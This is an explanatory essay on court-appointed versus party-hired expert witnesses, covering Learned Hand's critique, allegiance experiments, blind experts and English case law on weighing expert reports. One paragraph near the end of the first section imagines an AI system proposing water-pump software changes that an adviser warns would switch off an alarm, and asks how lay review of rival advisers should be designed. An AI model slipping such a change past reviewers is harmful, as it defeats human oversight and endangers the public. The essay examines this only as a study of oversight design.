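# Court-appointed neutral experts versus competing party experts

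## Why courts hear rival experts

Expert evidence is a specialist's opinion on a question that a court cannot answer from ordinary knowledge. In the United States, England, Australia and other common-law countries, each side in a dispute has usually found and paid its own experts, so courts often hear two qualified people contradict each other.

In an invented case, a warehouse roof collapses after a week of snow, and the owner sues the firm that designed the building. The firm had designed the roof to carry 150 kilograms per square metre. The owner's engineer estimates that the snow weighed about 100 kilograms per square metre and concludes that the steel joints were too weak. The design firm's engineer replies that a blocked drain had trapped meltwater under the snow, that the load was closer to 300 kilograms per square metre, and that the joints were sound. Both engineers hold the same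 licence and have investigated collapses for twenty years, and each has submitted sixty pages of calculations. The judge has no training in engineering but must decide why the roof fell.

### Witnesses, fact-finders and proof

Most people who testify in court are ordinary witnesses, who may normally report only what they observed themselves. A warehouse's night watchman can testify that he heard a crack at two in the morning, but not that metal fatigue caused it. An expert witness can testify about the cause, because the law lets experts give opinions, which *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023) defines as inferences from observations made by themselves or others. Before a jury hears such opinions, American judges check that the expert is qualified and that the testimony satisfies Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Only a limited number of people were near the warehouse that night, but a lawyer who dislikes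 one engineer's opinion can look for another engineer. This is one reason judges have long suspected party experts (experts whom one side chooses, instructs and pays) of bias.

The fact-finder is the person or group that decides what happened. In an American civil trial this is often a jury of lay people, while the judge rules on the law and on what evidence the jury may hear. Elsewhere the judge usually does both jobs. Edmond (2009) writes in *Merton and the Hot Tub* that by the late 1980s most Australian jurisdictions had followed England and effectively abolished the civil jury. This change matters less for technical questions than one might expect, because a judge knows no more about steel joints than a juror does. Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court acknowledged in *Science in the Courtroom* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that most judges are generalists without the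 scientific training that would help them evaluate scientific claims or the experts who make them.

In a civil case, the party that sues (the claimant in England, the plaintiff in the United States) carries the burden of proof and must show that its account is more likely than not. English and Australian lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard. The warehouse owner therefore has to persuade the judge that the probability of weak joints is above one half. If the two engineers leave the judge exactly undecided, the owner loses, so the judge can always decide the case. But the standard doesn't help the judge estimate the probability. A judge who cannot follow either engineer's calculations may remain undecided for that reason,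 and the owner then loses however good the owner's engineering evidence was.

Courts traditionally test an expert's opinion by cross-examination. After an expert has testified for one side, the other side's lawyer questions the expert and tries to expose mistakes, omissions and shaky assumptions. The owner's lawyer would ask the design firm's engineer how he knows that the drain was blocked, and what he would conclude if it had been clear. Questions like these work well when a lay person can recognise the weakness once somebody points it out.

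Cross-examining an expert can make a convincing show without helping the court find the facts. *Using the "Hot Tub"*, by Justice Rares of the Federal Court of Australia, retells a famous example. The English barrister Norman Birkett was cross-examining an engineer and fire assessor about the cause of a car fire, and began by asking, "What is the coefficient of the expansion of brass?" The witness could not make sense of the question and lost his credibility. Critics later noticed that the question had no single answer, because brass is a mixture and Birkett had not given the proportions of copper and zinc. A better expert might have asked for them and embarrassed Birkett. Either way, the court would have learned very little from the exchange about how the fire had started.

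### Learned Hand's objection

Rival expert witnesses appeared fairly late in legal history. In 1345 a court summoned surgeons to help determine whether a wound was fresh. Since the sixteenth century, English judges in shipping cases have sat with experienced master mariners from Trinity House, a seafarers' corporation, who advise them on who was at fault. Such technical advisers help the judge understand the evidence but do not testify, and the judge may reject their advice. Saks dates perhaps the first true expert witness, one who testified to a jury, to 1620. The English case *Folkes v. Chadd* concerned whether an embankment or natural forces had caused the decay of Wells Harbour, a question scientists still cannot answer definitively. By 1783 eminent engineers were appearing on both sides of the case.

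The best-known objection to the practice comes from Learned Hand, a lawyer who later became one of the most admired American judges. His paper, *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony*, appeared in a medical journal, the *Albany Medical Annals*, in November 1900 and in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. Hand assumed that courts should use expert knowledge and asked how they could best do so. He found two older methods. A court could pick jurors who already knew the relevant trade, or it could call in skilled people and choose whether to adopt their opinion. In practice, both had given way to a third method, in which skilled people appear before the jury as witnesses. Hand called this method an anomaly and thought that history explained its survival but did not justify it.

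Hand argued that a court calls an expert because the question lies outside the jurors' experience. If two experts then disagree, the jurors must choose between two statements, each resting on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". They cannot choose on the merits without that experience, and if they had it, nobody would have called the experts. In Hand's words, jurors need an expert "just because they are incompetent for such a task". He went further in a passage that Saks quotes, arguing that the only competent tribunal for such questions is one whose members have the specialised experience themselves.

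Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the expert's role a paradox and say it occurs twice in American trials, because a judge who is not an expert screens the evidence for jurors who are not experts either. The legal philosopher Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, asks readers to imagine two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Each group has heard the other's reasons and remains unconvinced. Someone then proposes to settle the matter by having a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both groups. This would be an absurd way to do mathematics, but it is close to what happens in a jury trial.

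A judge may be unable to decide between rival experts even after listening patiently to both. In *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush*, the philosopher Susan Haack compares scientific evidence to a crossword, in which the merit of any entry depends on its clue and on the entries that cross it. Whether a fact counts as evidence at all likewise depends on a mass of background knowledge. A lay person judging a scientific claim is then like an average American assessing a crossword with some clues in pidgin English and all the answers in Turkish, on the assumption that the solver knows the history of Istanbul. In the warehouse case, an engineer might point to a dull patch on a broken bolt as the sign of a slow crack. The judge can see the patch, but whether it is evidence of anything depends on how that grade of steel breaks in the cold, and the judge has only the two disagreeing experts' word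 on that.

Haack reports that Hand's remedy was a court-appointed expert, chosen by the judge rather than the parties. The idea is appealing because the lay tribunal would no longer have to choose between two hired experts, and the expert would not owe the job to anyone with a stake in the result. In effect, Hand wanted to bring back something like the second of his older methods. Almost a century later, in a 1997 Supreme Court opinion, Breyer similarly urged judges to use their power to appoint scientists.

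### How far the objection reaches

Hand's account of the problem is easier to accept than his solution. The English judge Sir George Jessel had already complained in 1876 that it was very difficult for a court to find an unbiased expert of its own. Haack raises the deeper worry that the evidence for many scientific claims is respectable but far from overwhelming, so even competent and honest specialists may disagree about them, or agree only that nobody knows. If the court in *Folkes v. Chadd* had appointed a single engineer, it would have heard one confident answer to an open question. An Australian judge, Justice Downes, whom Rares quotes with approval, called it a fallacy to assume "that in fields of expert knowledge there is only one answer". Rares adds that contradictory evidence can help a court simply by laying out the alternatives.

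A whole profession can also be wrong. For decades, American fire investigators relied on nearly two dozen "arson indicators", marks that supposedly showed that someone had set a fire on purpose. Hans and Saks describe the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom a jury convicted of murdering his children after the state's experts identified such marks in the remains of his house. A month after the conviction, a leading organisation of fire investigators published a summary of tests in which the indicators failed to distinguish arson from accidental fires. The state executed him in 2004. A neutral investigator from the same profession would very likely have repeated the mistake at his trial, with the added authority of a court appointment. This is a serious argument for letting each side bring its own expert, although doing so helps only a party that can find a dissenter. Saks warns that when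 one side has much easier access to a kind of expertise than the other, the lack of disagreement makes it look as if there is nothing to disagree about.

There is also a case for the lay fact-finder, because some of what looks like expert disagreement is really about ordinary facts. Rares recalls from his years as a barrister that opposing experts had often just started from different assumptions, and nobody had asked either what would follow from the other's. He cites an Australian case about a financial adviser whose clients stood to lose their homes. Two experts disagreed over whether to count the family home as part of a client's investments. When they gave evidence together, it emerged that one was measuring the risk of everything the client owned, while the other was measuring the risk that the investments would force the client to sell the home. They largely agreed once they saw this.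 The warehouse dispute may be similar. If both engineers accept that 300 kilograms would have brought down a sound roof and 100 would not, the case depends on whether the drain was blocked, and the caretaker who last cleaned it is a better witness on that than either engineer.

Research on medical negligence is also somewhat reassuring. Hans and Saks summarise several studies that compared jury verdicts with neutral physicians' confidential assessments of the same cases and generally found that the two agreed. The physicians' assessments are an imperfect benchmark, however, and agreement in the clear cases could hide problems in the close ones. Hans and Saks point out that trials tend to involve close cases, because the parties settle the easy ones beforehand. Jurors who feel lost may also rely on superficial signs such as a witness's credentials, which are little help when both sides have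 hired impressive experts.

Hand's objection is strongest when two experts accept the same facts, answer the same question and still reach opposite conclusions, and much weaker when they disagree over a fact, such as one about a drain.

### Four ways of hearing experts

Courts in the English-speaking world have settled on four main arrangements, all of which the warehouse judge might meet.

- With rival party experts, each side chooses, instructs and pays its own expert, and the other side cross-examines that expert. Edmond traces this to the adversarial tradition of leaving the selection of evidence to the parties.
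- With a court-appointed expert, the judge picks the specialist, who under US Federal Rule of Evidence 706 reports findings to the parties and, in the wording that the Federal Judicial Center reproduces, faces cross-examination by each of them.
- With a single joint expert, an arrangement of the courts of England and Wales, both sides together instruct one expert in place of one each.
- With concurrent evidence, which Australian courts developed and lawyers nicknamed "hot-tubbing", the opposing experts answer questions together in one session, usually after they have met without lawyers and written a joint report on what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

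The warehouse judge's problem also arises outside court. Suppose that an AI system proposes a change to the software that runs a town's water pumps, and that a lay reviewer, an official without the expertise to check the plan directly, must approve or reject it. One adviser says the change will prevent pressure failures. A second says it will switch off an alarm under certain conditions. Either adviser may be a person or another AI system. Both accounts are fluent, and both cite lines of code that the reviewer cannot read. Hand's argument applies almost unchanged, because the reviewer lacks the expertise to judge the plan and so cannot judge between the advisers either. She could refuse every disputed plan, much as a court rules against a claimant who fails to prove the claim, but then any objection, sound or not, would block a useful plan. Whoever designs the review must therefore choose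 between rival advisers, a neutral one, one that both sides have accepted, and opposing advisers questioned side by side. Courts have faced the same choice, with money and sometimes lives at stake, and have left a record of how each arrangement worked.

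## What being hired by one side does to an expert

Among both judges and lawyers in the United States, the main complaint about expert witnesses is that they take sides. In November 1998 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, sent a questionnaire to all 619 active federal trial judges. In 1999 it surveyed the lead lawyers from the trials those judges had described. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports the answers of 303 judges and 302 lawyers. Both groups rated how often they encountered each of twelve problems with expert testimony in civil cases, from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent).

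Judges and lawyers both rated experts who "abandon objectivity and become advocates for the side that hired them" as the most frequent problem, with averages of 3.69 among judges and 3.72 among lawyers. The expense of party experts came second, at 3.05 and 3.40. Conflict between experts "that defies reasoned assessment", which was Learned Hand's worry, averaged 2.76 and 3.13. Advocacy and expense were also the top two problems in the Center's 1991 survey of judges.

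The lawyers' answers are informative because lawyers choose the experts. But the survey measured impressions, and only about half of the judges replied. A judge watching an engineer under cross-examination also can't tell whether the engineer would have given the same opinion if hired by the other side.

### Selection, allegiance and briefing

An expert's evidence can favour the client for several reasons that look alike to the judge. One is selection. Suppose the warehouse owner's lawyer consults four engineers, three blame the blocked drain, and the lawyer calls the fourth to testify. The fourth engineer is honest and has not changed her mind, but the judge hears a minority opinion without knowing that it is one.

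Suppose the lawyer consults only one engineer, who starts out undecided and drifts toward the owner's case after taking the job. Psychologists call this drift adversarial allegiance. In a third version, the lawyer tells the engineer to assume the drain was clear, or leaves the photographs of standing water out of the file. The engineer reasons correctly from what he was given. This mechanism, briefing, can produce the kind of disagreement that Justice Rares described.

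A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. A code of conduct that reminds experts of their duty to the court might restrain allegiance, but it cannot correct selection, because the engineer the lawyer picked out of four was already impartial.

A survey by Krafka and colleagues gives some evidence of how often selection happens. When asked whether their client had retained any expert who did not testify, 32 per cent of the lawyers said yes. Of those, 56 per cent, or about 18 per cent of all the lawyers, had kept an expert as a possible witness and later decided not to call that person. The lawyers were not asked why, and a lawyer may drop an expert who speaks poorly or repeats what another witness will say. On the other hand, the survey covered only cases that reached trial, so it missed any clients who settled because their own expert gave them bad news.

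Some businesses have openly offered to find lawyers an expert who agrees with them. Kaplan (2005), in *Experts in the Courthouse*, a speech by a federal trial judge in New York, quotes an agency that promised lawyers a replacement if its first doctor rejected their legal theory: "we will provide you with the name of a second prospective expert". Kaplan also cites a study in which 84 per cent of lawyers said that how adamantly an expert supported their side was an important consideration in choosing one, and 64 per cent of experts thought that a willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. Lawyers therefore select for confidence as well as for a favourable opinion, and an expert who says that the evidence is weak may never testify.

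Letting each side choose its experts can mislead a court even when every witness is sincere. *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*, whose title refers to a 1993 Supreme Court decision on screening expert evidence, describes a hypothetical case in which experts' estimates of the damages run from $100,000 to $800,000, with a median around $350,000. If searching is cheap, one side will find an expert near $100,000 and the other an expert near $800,000, and the jury may hear from nobody near the middle. Jurors who sensibly split the difference would award $450,000, about $100,000 more than the median estimate. According to the same paper, a view held by only 16 per cent of experts can still supply one side with several witnesses, which makes the question look close even though most experts disagree with that side.

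Experts' own views can also affect which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate a defendant in a death-penalty case for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Most (68 per cent) would work for any of them, and 20 per cent would work for none. Another 9 per cent (18 people) would work for the defence but not the prosecution, while nobody would do the reverse. On a scale of support for the death penalty from 1 to 9, those 18 averaged 2.04, against 3.33 for the psychologists who would work for anyone. Eighteen people is a small group, and technical questions, such as how much snow a roof must bear, rarely involve moral convictions. But Neal suggests that opinions about whether people sue too much could similarly affect which side experts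 choose in ordinary civil cases.

Briefing is harder to measure because lawyers instruct experts in private. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 40 per cent of lawyers said that they had become more involved in preparing their experts' testimony since the 1993 decision. Among lawyers who had received a report from an opposing expert, 30 per cent complained that it failed to reveal the basis for the expert's opinions. These lawyers were not neutral critics, but a judge would have to examine that basis to find an assumption about the drain.

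### An experiment with a false client

In the most notorious examples of allegiance, experts seem to have sold their opinions. Kaplan recalls an old Louisiana compensation case in which a defence expert, asked whether the claimant was faking, replied that he would not have come to court otherwise. He added that if he had been testifying for the other side, he would have called it "a post-traumatic condition". Kaplan also cites a newspaper report about a radiologist who gave opinions on more than 76,000 asbestos claimants at $125 apiece. According to the report, a federal judge found that the radiologist first testified that 1,807 claimants had conditions consistent only with asbestosis, then later reported evidence of silicosis, a different lung disease, in the same people.

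These stories are weak evidence about the average expert, who tries to be fair, and court records can't show whether being hired by one side changes an expert's judgment. Ismail and Looman mention 23 Texas cases in which opposing experts had scored the same offender on a standard test of psychopathy. Agreement between the experts' scores was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Allegiance could explain this, but so could lawyers choosing experts they knew habitually gave high or low scores.

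To separate the two, Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and Rufino needed experts whom no lawyer had picked and who had not picked a side themselves. They reported the result in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that courts use to judge how dangerous a sex offender is. In exchange, the experts would return a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each. The offer attracted 118 people from 15 states, and 108 came back.

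A retired lawyer met the experts and told them that a large case was under way, though the case was fictitious. Some American states can confine a sex offender in a hospital after his prison sentence ends if they consider him too dangerous to release, and the experts were to score men facing this kind of confinement. The lawyer told a randomly chosen half of the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He talked to them for about fifteen minutes in terms that suited the side he claimed to represent.

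All the experts scored the same three files from real past cases. The researchers also gave some of them a fourth file, about a man with very few signs of psychopathy, to see whether the two sides would differ less when there was little room for lower scores. The two sides did differ somewhat less on that file. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the job was fake.

One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. An expert rates a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items, such as lack of remorse, for a total between 0 and 40. Experts usually treat a total of 30 or above as a sign of danger. On all three main files, the experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. The other test, the Static-99, estimates a man's risk of reoffending mostly from recorded facts such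 as his age and previous convictions. Its scores differed in the same direction, but by less.

The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. On the PCL-R, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairings. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. On the Static-99, the prosecution expert's score was higher by more than twice the test's standard error (its ordinary margin of scoring error) in 18 to 20 per cent of pairings. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not explain the differences.

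The contrast between 29 and 3 per cent probably overstates the effect of hiring. Neal gives the biggest effect in the experiment as 0.85, meaning the two sides' average scores lay 0.85 standard deviations apart. If that corresponds to a gap of about three points, scores within each side had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With that much spread, and scores that follow a bell curve, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher than the defence expert's in about 11 per cent of random pairings even if hiring made no difference. On this rough calculation, a good part of the conflict arose because experts were less consistent than the 3 per cent figure assumes, and hiring made large gaps two or three times as common. This is still a serious effect for a fifteen-minute conversation. If defence experts would give a man 28 on average, prosecution experts would give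 him about 31, putting him above the threshold.

The PCL-R probably showed more allegiance because its items leave more to judgment than something like a date of birth does. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* points to its reliance on clinical inference. Two careful readers of a file can disagree about whether a man feels remorse, and a slight leaning toward the client is enough to turn a doubtful 0 into a 1. A one-point shift on three of the twenty items would account for the whole gap.

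Experts can favor the side that hired them even when they use a factual test, because they still have to explain the score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts about a revised version of the Static-99 and found that they reported its results differently depending on the side they usually worked for. For example, experts choose which group of past offenders to compare the man with, and the same score looks more alarming when that group is high-risk. The survey asked about habits, however, so selection may explain part of the difference.

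### How far the finding goes

The experiment rules out selection, because it assigned experts to sides at random. It also rules out the effect of lawyers giving their experts different files, because everyone read the same ones. It doesn't show whether the client's identity or the lawyer's short talk caused the effect. Neal writes that the experts were "corrupted" simply by knowing where the referral came from, which is more than the design can show. There was also no group working for a neutral court, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which side shifted, or whether both did.

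It is hard to say whether allegiance is stronger or weaker in real cases than in the experiment. A real expert may spend months with a legal team and hope for more work from it, but also expects cross-examination, which might encourage caution. Murrie acknowledges in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not everyone in the experiment leaned toward the client.

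An expert's sincere claim to be independent is weak evidence of independence, because experts tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias toward the hiring side. Public employees named private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reviews surveys that found the same pattern. Forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and they thought willpower and introspection could correct it.

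Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to rate the credibility of an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant read a letter and a summary of a telephone call in which the request came from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was about 27 among participants working for the victim's lawyer and about 20 among those working for the defence. The differences between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance. When participants listed the evidence they had found most compelling, the defence's experts chose significantly more items that undermined the statement, differing from the experts for the victim's lawyer by 0.19 on a scale from -1 to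 +1.

Half of the participants used a method from intelligence analysis, in which they compared each piece of evidence with several rival explanations in a table and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to either measure. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments with similar letters. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance with the letters, and asking participants to consider both sides did not remove it. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters but found no allegiance effect.

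These experiments are weaker tests than the American one. More than half of the German participants were still students, and they earned a voucher worth five or seven euros and had no future client to please. The letters also varied what participants were told about the case along with which side they worked for. The defence's letter mentioned only reasons to doubt the statement, while the court's gave reasons on both sides. Participants working for the defence rated the difficulty of the case at about 35 out of 100, against 48 for those working for the court, perhaps because they had been given a simpler account.

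Together, the studies make a good case that allegiance affects how practising psychologists score something subjective. A judge couldn't use them to work out how much to adjust an engineer's estimate of a snow load for allegiance.

### Hiding the client from the expert

If experts lean toward whoever hired them, one remedy is to keep them from knowing who that was. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed doing this through "blind expertise." A party asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary chooses a qualified expert and pays for a review of the case without revealing which side asked. The warehouse owner could get an engineer's report this way and then decide whether to use it. Unlike a court appointment, this doesn't require the judge to act. But the party has to risk paying for an unwelcome opinion, and will want something in return.

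Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested whether jurors would reward a party for calling a blind expert. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. The study randomly varied whether one of the experts or neither was blind, and whether the judge explained blinding. Jurors found the blind expert significantly more credible. Robertson and Yokum report that a blind expert doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for the side that called one, or halved them for the opponent, and moved the damages by more than $100,000. For a party with an otherwise even chance of winning, doubled odds raise that chance to 67 per cent and halved odds reduce it to 33. They conclude that hiring a blind expert may make sense for a party even without a special jury instruction.

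The advantage may be smaller in other settings. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* describes later experiments, including one in which mock jurors deliberated on a civil case. These jurors again found blind experts more credible, but other facts of the case and their cultural values also weighed heavily in their discussions. In a simulated criminal trial, an acquittal was more likely when the defence called a blind expert, but the prosecution did not gain a similar benefit from calling one.

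All of these experiments measured persuasion, not whether blind experts are right more often. The argument that they are relies on the experiment by Murrie and colleagues. It is reasonable with respect to allegiance, since an engineer can hardly lean toward a client she cannot identify. But she could still guess the client from the way the questions are framed, and she will be misled if the file leaves out the photographs of the drain. The intermediary would therefore have to control the file as well as the client's name.

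Cost is another obstacle to blind expertise. The party pays for an intermediary as well as an expert, and pays again if the first opinion is unhelpful and it wants a second. It may also want an ordinary expert to help its lawyers prepare. Expense was already the second most frequent complaint in the Federal Judicial Center's survey, and these added costs make blind expertise better suited to a large malpractice claim than to a small dispute over a roof.

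The more fundamental objection is that the party may discard an unfavourable report. The Expert Institute's *"Blinding" Expert Witnesses*, an article by a company that sells expert services to lawyers, says that a party can end the relationship after such a report and that the other side cannot obtain it. Since honest experts sometimes disagree, a party with enough money could then commission blind reports until one helped. The party would again be selecting its expert, and this would be worse than the usual selection because the jury would give the chosen expert extra credit for independence.

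The article's answer is that lawyers would still have to disclose how many blind experts they had consulted. Disclosure would make a real difference if courts enforced it, because the number consulted affects how a judge should view the testimony. If a party consulted only one blind engineer and calls that engineer, the choice is close to a random draw from the intermediary's list, but if it consulted five and calls one, the judge should suspect that the other four disagreed.

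Blinding would help least when each side consulted just one blinded expert and the two still contradicted each other. The judge could be fairly confident that the disagreement was genuine, but would still have to decide which expert was right.

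## How judges choose between conflicting expert reports

An English judge who hears two contradictory experts must prefer one, reject both or accept parts of each, and then explain the decision in a judgment that a higher court can review. The UK Supreme Court gave one of the fullest recent discussions of how to assess an expert's report in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023). Only one expert gave evidence there on the disputed question, and the trial judge still found his report inadequate.

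### A holiday illness and a single report

In August 2014 Peter Griffiths took his wife and youngest son on a package holiday to Turkey sold by the travel company TUI. Two days after arriving, he fell ill with stomach cramps and diarrhoea. He had eaten a Burger King meal at Birmingham airport before the flight and only hotel food since. Three days later, still unwell, he ate a little at a restaurant in the local town. He began to recover, then fell ill again and went to hospital, where a stool sample showed several parasites and viruses. He still had symptoms when his claim went to trial in 2019. To win, he had to show that food or drink from the hotel had probably made him ill.

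Griffiths's expert, the microbiologist Professor Hugh Pennington, thought amoebic dysentery unlikely, partly because it usually begins gradually and causes bloody diarrhoea. He also thought the absence of vomiting made a virus less likely than bacteria. Of the organisms in the sample, he considered the parasite *Giardia* the most likely cause. It is fairly common in Turkey and takes 1 to 14 days to cause symptoms. Pennington then concluded in a single sentence that Griffiths had probably caught his illnesses from contaminated food or fluid at the hotel. He did not explain why the airport meal or the restaurant in town was a less likely source.

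TUI had a report from its own microbiologist but chose not to use it. It also missed the deadline for a report from a stomach specialist, and the court refused to let it rely on one. TUI's lawyers sent Pennington ten written questions, as English procedure allows, but did not ask for him to be cross-examined at the trial. They revealed their detailed criticisms of his report the afternoon before the trial.

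The trial judge believed Griffiths and his wife but dismissed the claim because she could not find "a clear train of logic" connecting the incubation periods to the hotel food. Pennington had not ruled out the meals eaten elsewhere or other sources of infection, such as a leaking nappy in the swimming pool. She also wondered why he thought bacteria were more likely than viruses when the hospital had found parasites and viruses but no bacteria. These were reasonable questions, but nobody had asked Pennington to answer them.

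On the first appeal, a High Court judge ruled for Griffiths. He held that when nobody contradicts an expert, the court should check only that the report meets certain minimum standards, and should not weigh it like a disputed report. The Court of Appeal reversed him by two votes to one. The majority thought that a judge may always weigh an expert's evidence, and that a party may save its criticisms for its closing speech unless it is accusing the expert of dishonesty. Lord Justice Bean dissented, and described holding back criticisms in this way as "litigation by ambush".

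The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Bean that Griffiths had not had a fair trial. Lord Hodge, who wrote the judgment, held that a party who wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must generally challenge it in cross-examination. This rule applies to experts as well as ordinary witnesses, and to accusations of poor reasoning as well as dishonesty. It exists partly to be fair to the witness and the party who called him, but it also helps the judge, who otherwise cannot tell whether an expert left a point out of a report because he overlooked it or because he thought it too obvious to write down.

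Lord Hodge suspected that Pennington had left some of his reasoning implicit because the claim was fairly small. In his written answers, Pennington had said that he considered how long Griffiths had been at the hotel, and that the type and frequency of any meals elsewhere would matter. Lord Hodge inferred from this a simple argument that Griffiths had eaten all but two of his meals at the hotel, where he and his wife described poor hygiene. The court called the report terse and said it left many questions unanswered, but decided that the claim succeeded on this evidence.

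Judges do not have to accept everything an unchallenged expert writes. According to Lord Hodge, a judge may still reject an assertion made without reasoning, a report with an obvious mistake or contradiction, or an opinion based on facts that turn out to be wrong. A judge may also reject an opinion if the expert had a fair chance to answer a criticism in writing and did not. He recommended focused written questions as a cheap way to challenge experts in small claims. TUI could have asked why Pennington discounted the two outside meals. Its question about food eaten outside the hotel was too general to warn him of the criticism.

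The decision allows a weak report to prevail when the other side does not challenge it. That drawback seems acceptable, since the other side could usually have exposed the weakness most easily.

### What a judge can test

When both sides call experts, the judge has much more information for assessing their evidence. Court rules and earlier judgments suggest several checks, most of which require little training in the experts' subject.

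When expert reports conflict, a judge can most easily check whether each expert started from the right facts. English rules require experts to set out the facts and instructions behind their opinions, so a judge can compare them with the other evidence.

The judge then looks at whether the expert's reasoning leads from those facts to the conclusion. Lord Hodge quoted a Scottish judge's remark that "what carries weight is the reasoning, not the conclusion". A lay person can often notice a missing step, a contradiction or an alternative that the expert never considered, but may need technical knowledge to tell whether a step is sound. The trial judge in *Griffiths* could see that Pennington had dealt only briefly with the viruses, but would have needed another microbiologist's evidence to know whether he was right to do so.

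A good report also deals with the best argument against it. Experts in England must summarise any range of opinion and give reasons for their own position within it. In *Eckersley v Binnie*, a 1988 appeal, Lord Justice Bingham thought that judges should similarly give a coherent, reasoned rebuttal when they reject a coherent, reasoned expert opinion, unless there is some other good reason to discount it. If one engineer explains why the drain mattered and the other merely repeats that it didn't, the judge has a reason to prefer the first, though only a modest one, because the second may be right but bad at explaining why.

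Judges also ask whether an expert is testifying within their expertise. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a joint but may know little about how cold steel cracks. However, judges may still reject the evidence of an expert in the right field. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, a 1953 Scottish case discussed by the Supreme Court, a householder claimed that blasting for a sewer had damaged his property. The defence's explosives experts said that the blasting could not have caused the damage. The householder had no explosives expert, but other witnesses, including an architect, an engineer and a builder, blamed the vibrations. The courts preferred the householder's evidence. English judges have even preferred honest eyewitnesses to an expert whose mistake they could not identify, as in the road accident case summarised in LCCSA's *Armstrong & Anor v First York* (2005).

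Finally, the judge considers what each expert conceded in written answers, in a joint report or under cross-examination. A concession on the central point can decide a case. Small concessions are harder to interpret, because an expert who admits the weaknesses in their opinion may be more trustworthy than one who admits nothing. Judges sometimes treat a refusal to concede anything as a sign of partisanship. The Academy of Experts' *Great North Eastern Rlwy Ltd v JLT Corporate Risks Ltd* quotes a judge who found that an expert had not taken the objective approach that courts expect. The Academy, a professional body for expert witnesses, warns that published criticism of this kind can follow an expert for the rest of their career.

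The judge may still believe neither side. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about a ship that had sunk in calm seas after water poured into the engine room. The owners blamed a collision with a submerged submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine extremely improbable but accepted it because he had ruled out the insurers' explanation. The House of Lords held that he could have found the cause unproved, in which case the owners would lose. A judge who compares two reports can easily forget this option and accept the better explanation even when it is a poor one.

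### Opinions that do not withstand logic

English law gives expert opinion unusual protection in professional negligence cases. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, even if other doctors disagree. The judge therefore does not have to decide which group has the better view.

In 1997, the House of Lords limited this protection in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho was two years old when he suffered catastrophic brain damage in a London hospital after his breathing failed. One question was whether a doctor, had one come to see him, would have been negligent not to put a tube into his airway. Five experts called for Patrick said any competent doctor would have done it, and three called for the hospital disagreed. The House of Lords held that a court need not accept a professional opinion merely because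 distinguished experts hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and where it involves risks, the experts must have weighed them against the benefits.

Patrick's claim still failed. According to a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, an opinion held by distinguished experts will rarely fail to withstand logical analysis. The test therefore excludes indefensible opinions but does little to help a judge choose between two defensible ones. This limit is sensible for a judge without medical training, but most expert disputes that reach trial are probably between defensible opinions.

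### Explaining the choice

English judges must also say why they preferred one expert. In the leading case, *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the buyers of a flat sued over a valuer's report they had relied on. The main question was whether the building already had subsidence when the valuer surveyed it. According to The Independent, each side called a valuer and an engineer, and the judge ruled for the defendants because he preferred their experts. He gave no reasons for the preference. Everyone accepted that the evidence could have supported his conclusion, according to *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. The Court of Appeal still ordered a new trial.

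The Court of Appeal reasoned that when experts exchange arguments, a judge has to engage with them and explain which are better. Having to write down reasons also makes it more likely that the decision is based on reasons. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, quotes a more recent judgment, according to which the losing party needs reasons to understand why they lost and decide whether to appeal.

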